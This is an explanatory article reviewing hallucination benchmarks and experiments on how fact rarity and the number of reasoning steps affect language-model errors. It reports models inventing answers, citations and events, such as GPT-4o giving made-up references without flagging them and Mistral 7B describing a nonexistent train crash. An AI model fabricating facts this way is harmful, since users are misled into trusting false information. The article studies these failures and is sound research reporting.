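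Adversarial wording appears in 55% of the reasoning questions but only 39% of the others, and it raises the hallucination rate for most models. If reasoning were a strong trigger by itself, the combination of reasoning and adversarial wording should have pushed the rate for reasoning questions well above the rest.

The mix of question types may explain this. The 220 reasoning questions consist of 101 confusion questions, 66 knowledge questions, 37 calculations and 16 false premises. Most of the calculations are no harder than school arithmetic, such as working out how far apart two runners will be after two hours if one covers 4 kilometres an hour and the other 3. Strong models rarely get such arithmetic wrong. Three of the five models that do worse on reasoning are Fanar, Jais and Noon, small Arabic models that also have trouble with the calculations.

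The gap is too small to show that reasoning protects against hallucination. GPT-5 hallucinated on 46 of the 220 reasoning questions and 162 of the other 607, a difference that could be due to chance. The 12 models all answered the same questions, so their results aren't 12 independent confirmations. The table does show that the reasoning label doesn't predict a higher hallucination rate in this set.

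Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinate more on questions labelled cultural than on the whole set. The average rate is 67% for questions with the label and 52% for those without it. Many of the cultural questions ask for facts that probably appear rarely in the training text, such as the Bahraini name for a medium-sized *shaari* fish, or the word for the payment that a pearl diver received halfway through the season. This fits the theory that rare facts cause hallucinations. However, Alansari and Luqman did not measure how often each fact appears in any training text, and 82 of the 308 cultural questions are also confusion questions.

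### How the filter can reverse a ranking

For HalluScore's first 327 questions, Alansari and Luqman kept only those on which at least three of the 17 models hallucinated. The average hallucination rate on these questions therefore had to be at least 3/17, or about 18%, regardless of topic. This filter can also change which question type appears to cause the most hallucinations, as a made-up example shows.

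Suppose the pool contains 100 riddles and 100 questions about obscure dates. Twenty of the riddles fool 12 models each, and the other 80 fool none. Ninety of the date questions fool five models each, and the other ten fool none.

| | Average rate before the filter | Questions kept | Average rate after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles | 14% | 20 | 71% |
| Obscure dates | 26% | 90 | 29% |

Before filtering, the date questions cause almost twice as many hallucinations as the riddles. After filtering, the riddles have more than twice the hallucination rate of the date questions, because the filter has removed all the easy riddles. Filtering will therefore make a type with a few questions that often cause hallucinations and many that rarely do look worse than a type that is moderately difficult throughout.

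It would help to know how many questions of each type the filter removed, but Alansari and Luqman assigned the type labels only after the selection. They say only that many of the discarded questions were straightforward factual questions or did not require complex reasoning. This is some evidence for their view of reasoning, and arguably better evidence than the final rates, because it concerns the pool before the filter. But straightforward questions are easy by definition, so it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of difficulty. The other 500 questions never went through the filter, but they target the weaknesses it had revealed.

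Models tend to fail on the same questions. Of the questions on which Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 hallucinated, both hallucinated on 61.6%. If their failures were unrelated, the overlap would be about 21%. So something about the questions affects whether models hallucinate. However, the filter raises the overlap by favouring questions on which several models fail, and related models probably share training text.

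The questions that models get wrong may not share a type. Some models correctly said that cracking your fingers doesn't cause disease, but wrongly suggested a link when the question mentioned arthritis. Both questions concern the same misconception, but a small change in wording changed the answer.

### PRISM's four kinds of failure

Wu and colleagues sort questions by the cause of failure that each is meant to test. PRISM has 9,448 questions in 65 tasks, and each task belongs to one of four types:

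- **Knowledge error**: the model's memory holds wrong or outdated information.
- **Missing knowledge**: the model lacks the information.
- **Reasoning error**: the model has the necessary facts but combines them wrongly.
- **Instruction-following error**: the answer breaks an explicit rule, such as a ban on commas.

PRISM tested 24 models, including some of the strongest from late 2025. The table shows what PRISM calls the hallucination rate for five of them.

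| Model | Knowledge error | Missing knowledge | Reasoning error | Instruction-following error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 7.9% | 28.3% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 23.4% |

Reasoning errors have the highest rate for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, and missing knowledge has the lowest for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5.2, the rate for reasoning is more than four times the rate for missing knowledge. These rates do not measure how many hallucinations faulty reasoning or missing facts cause.

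The hallucination rate is 100 minus the score, averaged over the tasks of each type, so every lost mark counts as hallucination. Two of the ten reasoning tasks are code generation and mathematics, which includes competition problems. GPT-5.2 lost 69% of the marks in code and 63% in mathematics. The model that graded the code gave equal weight to correctness, completeness, efficiency and readability. A program that works but is slow or hard to read therefore adds to the hallucination rate, though it contains no false statement.

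The tasks for missing knowledge mainly test whether a model abstains. Sixteen of the 22 deal with invented subjects, recent events or private information. One question asks for the full transcript of what the French representative said at a closed meeting of the UN Security Council. The correct reply is "No_Info", which the sample prompts tell the model to give when it lacks the information. GPT-5.2 lost an average of only 0.6% of the marks on these 16 tasks. It can decline obviously unanswerable questions when the prompt tells it how, but this is weak evidence of whether it would invent a date of birth for a real but little-known person.

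The averaging makes this worse because every task counts equally. The twelve tasks about invented subjects contain 20% of the missing-knowledge questions but account for 55% of the weight in the rate.

Some correct answers may also lose marks. PRISM treats Netflix's acquisition of Warner Bros. as an event that models cannot know about, so a model whose training text covered it would be marked wrong for answering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out for models with undisclosed training cutoffs. Grok 4.1 scored only 51% on one set of questions about recent events, while most models scored above 95%. It may have invented answers or known some of them.

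The other six missing-knowledge tasks cover subjects such as medicine and science. Comparing them with the eight reasoning tasks other than mathematics and code gives a different ranking.

| Model | Reasoning, without mathematics and code | Missing knowledge, specialist subjects only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 28% |
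| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 41% |

Removing a few tasks reverses the order, so that missing knowledge is worse for four of the five models and reasoning is worse only for the small Llama model. This can happen because Wu and colleagues did not match the question types for difficulty. They also discarded questions they judged trivial. The new ranking isn't the true one either. On one set of science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 87% and GPT-5.1 only 38%. Two successive versions of a model are unlikely to differ that much in knowledge, so the gap more likely comes from how readily they answer "No_Info".

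PRISM tests rare facts only lightly. Wu and colleagues looked for little-known encyclopedia entries when they built the knowledge-error tasks, but they acknowledge that PRISM may not cover rare information well enough because it relies on authoritative, fixed sources.

### What a ranking of types can show

The two benchmarks' results are compatible because their labels mean different things. A reasoning question in HalluScore is typically a riddle, a link between two facts or a simple sum, while PRISM's reasoning tasks include competition mathematics and whole programs. HalluScore's knowledge questions usually have an answer that the model must recall, but most of PRISM's missing-knowledge tasks reward the model for declining to answer. DeepSeek-R1 has a rate of 58% on HalluScore, which counts confident falsehoods, and an average of 17% on PRISM, which counts lost marks.

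Both results also fit the theory that errors build up with each step, because a model has far fewer chances to make a mistake in a two-step riddle than in a long proof. But neither benchmark records how many steps each question takes, so neither can test this explanation.

A third comparison, *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025), tested six older models, five of them small, on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and on several sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The models hallucinated most on one of the mathematics sets and on arts and humanities, and least on general knowledge and geography. So questions that mainly require recall had some of the highest and some of the lowest hallucination rates. The question types also overlap here, because many *Jeopardy!* clues are indirect and the model has to infer what they refer to.

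Scores by type are still useful for comparing models. In PRISM, the ranking of models by knowledge errors agrees fairly well with the ranking by reasoning errors (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only weakly with the ranking by instruction-following errors (0.26). Separate scores can therefore help a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work. They can also reveal weaknesses that persist in strong models. For example, GPT-5 hallucinated on 31% of HalluScore's adversarial questions.

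Varying one property of a question at a time gives better evidence about causes, and Lin and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2021. To test whether models were failing on TruthfulQA because of its odd phrasing rather than the misconceptions, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models were more truthful than smaller ones on the altered questions, and the largest did well, even though the largest models had done worst on the originals. Because both versions had the same form, the phrasing could not explain most of the failures.

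## Experiments that vary how rare a fact is

HalluScore and PRISM do not record how often each fact appears in the training text, so they cannot show how much rarity matters. Other researchers have counted the appearances, estimated them, or controlled them by building the training data themselves. With all three approaches, models do worse on rarer facts. Models differ much more in whether they guess or abstain on these facts.

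### How to measure rarity

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is the number of training documents that state it. People can't read hundreds of billions of words to find those documents, so Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that recognizes the names of people, places and things. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The software took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

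The count is approximate, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matching documents for a set of trivia questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Requiring both names matters because famous people have obscure facts too. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name by itself did not predict whether models answered correctly.

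Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders often need a substitute for counting how often a fact appears in it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Page views are easy to obtain and work for any model, but they measure readers' interest rather than the amount of text, and they describe the subject rather than the particular fact. Another option is to count relevant documents in a public collection. This is fairly safe, since Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that are rare in one large collection are mostly rare in others (the correlations between counts from five collections run from 0.87 to 0.97).

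Counts and page views can only show a correlation, since rare facts may differ from common ones in other ways. To show that frequency itself changes the answers, researchers have to change the training data. They can delete documents and retrain the model, or build a synthetic data set in which they choose how often each fact appears.

### More documents, more correct answers

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, whose training text is public. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model got 25% right when about 10 training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% right when about 10,000 did. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. They found the same trend on another dataset, Natural Questions.

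These results measure accuracy, not hallucination. But the prompts contained only examples of questions with answers, which did little to encourage the models to abstain, so most of their misses were probably wrong answers rather than abstentions.

Questions about rare facts are difficult for models because the answers are hard to recall, not because the questions are hard to understand. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with the human annotators of Natural Questions, who could see the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be plain factual ones. GPT-Neo models also did better on rare facts than on common ones when they were given the right paragraph.

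The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on C4, a collection of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both names, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first model could rarely answer them.

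The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. This general decline is unlikely to explain why accuracy fell a lot on common facts and only a little on rare ones. The experiment's result is narrower than the trend in BLOOM's accuracy. Deleting all the relevant documents shows that they matter, but not how much accuracy a model gains when their number goes from 10 to 100.

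### Famous and obscure subjects in the same words

HalluScore's questions differ in wording as well as in subject. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They wrote a template for each of 16 relationships, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and filled in subjects that ranged from famous to obscure. A question about who directed a blockbuster therefore has the same wording as one about who directed an obscure film.

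The ten models tested were more accurate on more popular subjects for almost every relationship. The correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of page views was about 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. A small model answers few of the questions correctly at any level of popularity, so popularity makes less difference to its accuracy.

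Questions about which country something is in were an exception, because accuracy on them was high and did not depend on popularity. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models guess the country from the subject's name. Directors and authors are much harder to guess, and on questions about them the larger models were clearly better when the subject was popular. This fits the theory behind the singleton bound, which covers only facts that a model cannot work out from other facts.

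*Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports a similar decline for GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B. It sorts subjects into popular, moderately popular and obscure, and both models' overall accuracy fell from each group to the next. Even for popular subjects, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly.

### Larger models and search

The two papers from 2022 seem to disagree about whether larger models know more rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that size mostly helps with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily as BLOOM models got larger, and called size highly beneficial.

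Part of the disagreement is about what counts as rare. Kandpal and colleagues defined rare facts as Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, but Mallen and colleagues point out that popular subjects dominate that dataset. The least popular PopQA subjects are probably more obscure. The BLOOM trend is also slow, since accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from it and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who can see the relevant text. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that competitive accuracy would take 10¹⁵. The largest BLOOM model has 176 billion parameters, so the model would have to be several million or several thousand times larger, depending on the estimate.

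Both figures apply only if nothing but the size changes. Developers have since changed their training data and methods too, and recent models do far better on obscure facts than models from 2022 did.

Search helps most with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three paragraphs that a simple keyword search had found on Wikipedia. Accuracy improved for both common and rare facts, and most for the rarest. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a GPT-Neo model with a search system and only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3.

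But a bad search result can spoil an answer the model would have got right. The table shows how GPT-3's answers on PopQA changed when Mallen and colleagues added one paragraph from a search.

| Without search | With search | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
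| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Search corrected 17% of the answers and made 10% wrong, for a net gain of 7 percentage points. The newly wrong answers were concentrated among questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could often answer without search. Mallen and colleagues therefore tried searching only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold. The best version of this method reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points above the best method that used the same approach for every question.

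### Setting the singleton rate

Retraining shows that frequency matters, but the singleton bound specifically concerns facts that appear exactly once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by varying the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a list from only the item before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by repeating some records more than others.

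The trained models then generated new records, and any record that did not match a real film counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

That supports the predicted direction but tests the bound only loosely. The theorem sets the minimum hallucination rate at the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. A hallucination rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton is therefore consistent with the theorem only because the model was badly calibrated. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models and data sets, so they treat the bound as a guide and do not test it as an exact formula.

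They repeated the experiment with four small neural language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family. This time the training data were biographies of 10,000 invented people, each with a birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job and employer. Because the people were invented, they could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

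Miao and Kearns also lowered hallucination without changing the singleton rate. Late in training the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generated them more often and doubtful ones less often. This is the theorem's trade-off between hallucination and calibration.

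Repetition isn't yet a practical remedy for chatbots. The GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of current chatbots, hallucinated more after late repetition. Early repetition reduced their rate, but only by 8–10%. The experiments also measured hallucination in biographies the models wrote freely, not in answers to questions. When Miao and Kearns asked the T5 model for particular facts, its accuracy was about the same as before the repetition, while ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. The model had learned to avoid facts it hadn't learned from its training data, which is little help when a user asks for one.

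### Knowing a fact and guessing at it

Tests that count abstentions separately show what a model does when it doesn't know a rare fact. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed ambiguous questions and near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when Colombian towns were founded) and corrected or dropped wrong answer keys. A typical question asks for the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's date of birth. Only 7.3% of the questions need several steps, so most errors must be failures of recall. Models that could use search tools scored nearly 100%.

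The table gives results for five models without tools. The error rates and the hallucination rates among non-correct answers are calculated from the scores that Haas and colleagues report.

| Model | Right | Wrong (error rate) | Abstained | Hallucination rate among non-correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 95% |
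| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 28% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly and almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4 got far fewer right but had the lowest error rate of the five models. Its accuracy may understate how many questions it could have answered correctly, because it often abstained. When they did answer, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were each right about 54% of the time.

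AA-Omniscience tests models on facts that only an expert should know, such as the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Jackson and colleagues found in November 2025 that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to 64% and GPT-5 to 81%. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a program that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth.

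Models have improved a great deal since then. In the fall of 2026, the testing firm that runs the benchmark released a harder version that left out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports a top accuracy of 68%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate among non-correct answers was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. That same season, the firm reported much higher rates for two other leading models, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

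The benchmark's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, makes it possible to work out the error rates as well. If *A* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate among non-correct answers, then:

- Net score = *A* − *h* × (1 − *A*)

Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon has 54. So Opus 5.5 gets about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus 5.5 answers somewhat more questions correctly, but it is also more than three times as likely to give a wrong answer.

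The tendency to guess can change quickly between versions of a model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate among non-correct answers fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines to answer almost everything.

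Most plausibly, rarity largely determines whether a model knows a fact, and training determines whether it guesses when it doesn't. The claim about training is an inference from comparing finished models that answered the same questions under the same instructions, since nobody outside the companies can see what they changed in training. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience also don't count how many documents mention each fact, though many of their questions are probably hard because the facts are rare.

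### Dates, places and smaller languages

Some kinds of fact cause more errors than others. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, sampled 2,000 facts from Wikidata and turned them into questions for GPT-4o and the open model Qwen-2.5-72B. Both models declined fewer than 3% of the questions, so the hallucination rates are close to plain error rates. In English, GPT-4o's rates were:

- 34.2% for dates and other facts about time
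- 31.7% for relationships, such as who married whom
- 16.5% for quantities
- 12.8% for geography

Geography questions probably have the best results for the same reason as the country questions in PopQA, which is that a name often gives a clue to the place. Dates offer few clues and have many plausible wrong answers. But quantities also have many possible wrong values, and GPT-4o got only half as many quantities wrong as dates, so the number of alternatives can't be the whole explanation.

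Both models did worse in languages with less text online.

| Model | English | Medium-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

A fact that is common in English may be rare in languages with small Wikipedias, so we would expect this result if rarity causes errors. But it is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, because models also understand these languages less well, and the facts people record in them may be about less famous subjects.

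Invented references follow a similar pattern. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and then looked up every reference. For major depression, which researchers have studied very heavily, 4 of 68 references did not exist, compared with 17 of 60 for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 for body dysmorphic disorder. Three topics are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between 6% and almost 30% is large. GPT-4o did not indicate which references it had made up.

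### Things that do not exist

The extreme case of a rare fact is one about something that appears in no document. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 plausible names, such as "pericline circuit", "hemophilia lymphoma" and a holiday called the "Octave of Florian", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any name that occurred even once in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. The only good answer to a question about one of these names is that it is unknown or does not exist, so the error rate equals the hallucination rate among non-correct answers.

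Jung and Gonen varied the form of the question. Some prompts asked whether something exists, and others assumed it does by asking what it means or when or where it originated. The table gives the hallucination rates for about a thousand invented terms, without search.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
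| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

When asked directly, most of the models could usually identify a term as not real. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6% of the terms as real, but it explained the meaning of 42% of them. So a model may be able to identify something as probably not real and still describe it when a question assumes it exists.

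The rates for meaning may be somewhat too high. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase might reasonably explain it as a skin reaction to the drug. A model that gave this explanation without a caveat would count as hallucinating. This is less of a problem for questions about dates and places, because nothing in the term suggests a date or a place.

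Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama's largest version explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the small one. However, the models with the lowest rates tended to abstain more often on real, common concepts.

Invented names are useful for studying rare ones only if models treat the two alike. To check this, Jung and Gonen also asked models about real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma and others that appear at least 500 times. Across eight models and several kinds of prompt, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only at 0.31 with those for common ones. PhantomBench is therefore a reasonable guide to how readily a model abstains on rare subjects. It doesn't measure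 how often the model's answers about them are wrong, because an answer about a rare but real disease may be right.

Replies that count as abstentions can still contain hallucinations. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found false information in 11. When they asked Mistral 7B about the invented "Delta Air train crash", it replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017.

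## Experiments that vary how much reasoning a question needs

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has every fact it needs. Researchers study such errors by putting all the facts in the prompt, or using facts as simple as the multiplication table, and then adding steps that depend on earlier ones. In most of these experiments, accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, although recent models can handle many more steps than 2023 models could. Some wrong answers come from mistakes in the working, and others from false statements about the question itself, such as asserting a friendship that the prompt never mentions.

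Most of these tests do not record whether the model expressed doubt, so their results are error rates.

### Multiplication by number of digits

Long multiplication is convenient for such experiments because the number of steps is known. Multiplying two 3-digit numbers by the school method takes nine one-digit products, plus carrying and adding, while two 5-digit numbers take 25 products. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of 3-digit by 3-digit problems right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on 5-digit by 5-digit problems, the largest tested. That drop is steeper than a constant risk of error per one-digit product would predict, since a model with 59% accuracy on nine products should still get about 23% right on 25.

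Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions had the same result, and so did a much longer training run that cost $50,000. They found that the partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data far more often than those behind wrong answers. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations and had not learned the general method.

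If so, a longer problem is harder both because it has more steps and because the model is less likely to have seen its parts before, so tests that add digits can't fully separate the effects of reasoning load and rarity.

The number of digits is also only a rough measure of the work involved. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) multiplies the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits, and finds that the result predicts accuracy well. This measure is 12 for 300 × 200 and 36 for 347 × 286, although both problems have six digits. Carrying also makes a difference. In *Close enough?* (2026), a small Qwen model was more accurate on products that required no carrying.

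Models have improved a lot since 2023. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of 3-digit multiplications without writing out any steps, but even the leading models still can't solve 5-digit ones this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stay above 50% accuracy up to 8-digit multiplication, while smaller models' accuracy drops sharply at four digits and every model tested fails at 15.

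### Extra clauses in word problems

Word problems are closer to what people ask. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set and wrote versions with one clause removed, one added or two added. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10. The prompts included eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

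| Version | Price of the call | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma2-9b-it | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | $36 | 94.4% | 92.5% | 84.4% | 93.6% |
| Standard | $31 | 94.9% | 91.7% | 79.1% | 92.7% |
| One clause more | $24 | 93.9% | 81.1% | 68.1% | 95.4% |
| Two clauses more | $18 | 88.0% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 94.0% |

Two extra clauses roughly halved the accuracy of the small Gemma model and lowered GPT-4o's by about seven percentage points. They made no clear difference to o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

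Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall faster with each added clause, and take this as a sign that models match patterns and do not reason formally. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, the number of reasoning steps varies from clause to clause. In the phone problem, the discount clause requires the model to compare the bill with $10, work out 25% of it and subtract. A steeper fall could mean that the second clause adds more steps than the first. The fall also probably doesn't reflect a limit that all language models share, because o1-preview was unaffected.

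Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to the questions, which lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, including o1-preview. This experiment varies the amount of irrelevant information while keeping the number of necessary steps the same.

### Two linked facts

Some questions require a model to recall two facts in sequence. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it must recall that Stevie Wonder sang it and then that his mother was Lula Mae Hardaway. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked GPT-3 models two-step questions like this and then asked each step separately. When the models answered both steps correctly, they still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Larger models answered more of the single-step questions correctly, but this failure rate did not fall.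 Prompting the models to write down the intermediate answer reduced it.

Later models can sometimes combine two facts without writing out the steps, depending on the kind of fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested models on pairs of facts that the models knew separately. Without written steps, the best models combined about 80% of the pairs when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. They did far better when they could write out the steps. So a model can know both facts and still answer wrongly because it has not connected them.

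### Long procedures

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argued in 2025 that a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, measured accuracy per step on three kinds of task, each requiring between 5 and 50 steps:

- **Grid**: rotate, shift and swap the contents of a 3 × 3 grid.
- **Variables**: keep track of seven variables while their values change.
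- **Alliances**: keep track of who is allied with whom among ten parties, where each new alliance or rivalry can imply others.

The table gives the estimated accuracy per step and, in brackets, the number of steps at which the model should have an even chance of being right.

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.9% (9) | 98.7% (53) | 86.3% (5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0% (10) | 95.0% (14) | 73.6% (2) |
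| DeepSeek | 92.4% (9) | 95.5% (15) | 68.4% (2) |

Claude's accuracy per step is only about six percentage points higher on the variables than on the grid, yet it can handle nearly six times as many steps on the variables.

A constant risk per step describes Claude's results on the variables well. The formula predicts 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and Claude got 55%. It works less well on the grid. It predicts 48% at 10 steps, where Claude got 25%, and 2.5% at 50 steps, where Claude got 10%. With only 40 trials at each length, the difference at 50 steps could be chance, but the difference at 10 steps is too large for that.

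The alliance task looks much harder partly because of how Chapra and colleagues count steps. They count a new alliance as one step, but the model may have to update many other relationships as a result. Differences in accuracy per step between tasks therefore don't show that models are worse at one kind of reasoning. The models were also older and not specially trained to reason, so the step counts are out of date.

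### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

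The models' accuracy fell to almost zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but models began to fail at around eight discs, which require 255 moves. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving abilities and have trouble following exact procedures.

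Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen made three main objections:

- **Output limits.** The answer had to list every move, and a long enough list would not fit in the space allowed. In another user's repeat of the experiment, a model described the pattern and then broke off "to avoid making this too long".
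- **Impossible puzzles.** In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Some versions had no solution, and the scoring counted every answer to them as a failure.
- **A different answer format.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

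The objection about impossible puzzles is clearly right. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle has a solution if and only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but Apple's tests included six or more. Impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which has a solution of only 11 moves.

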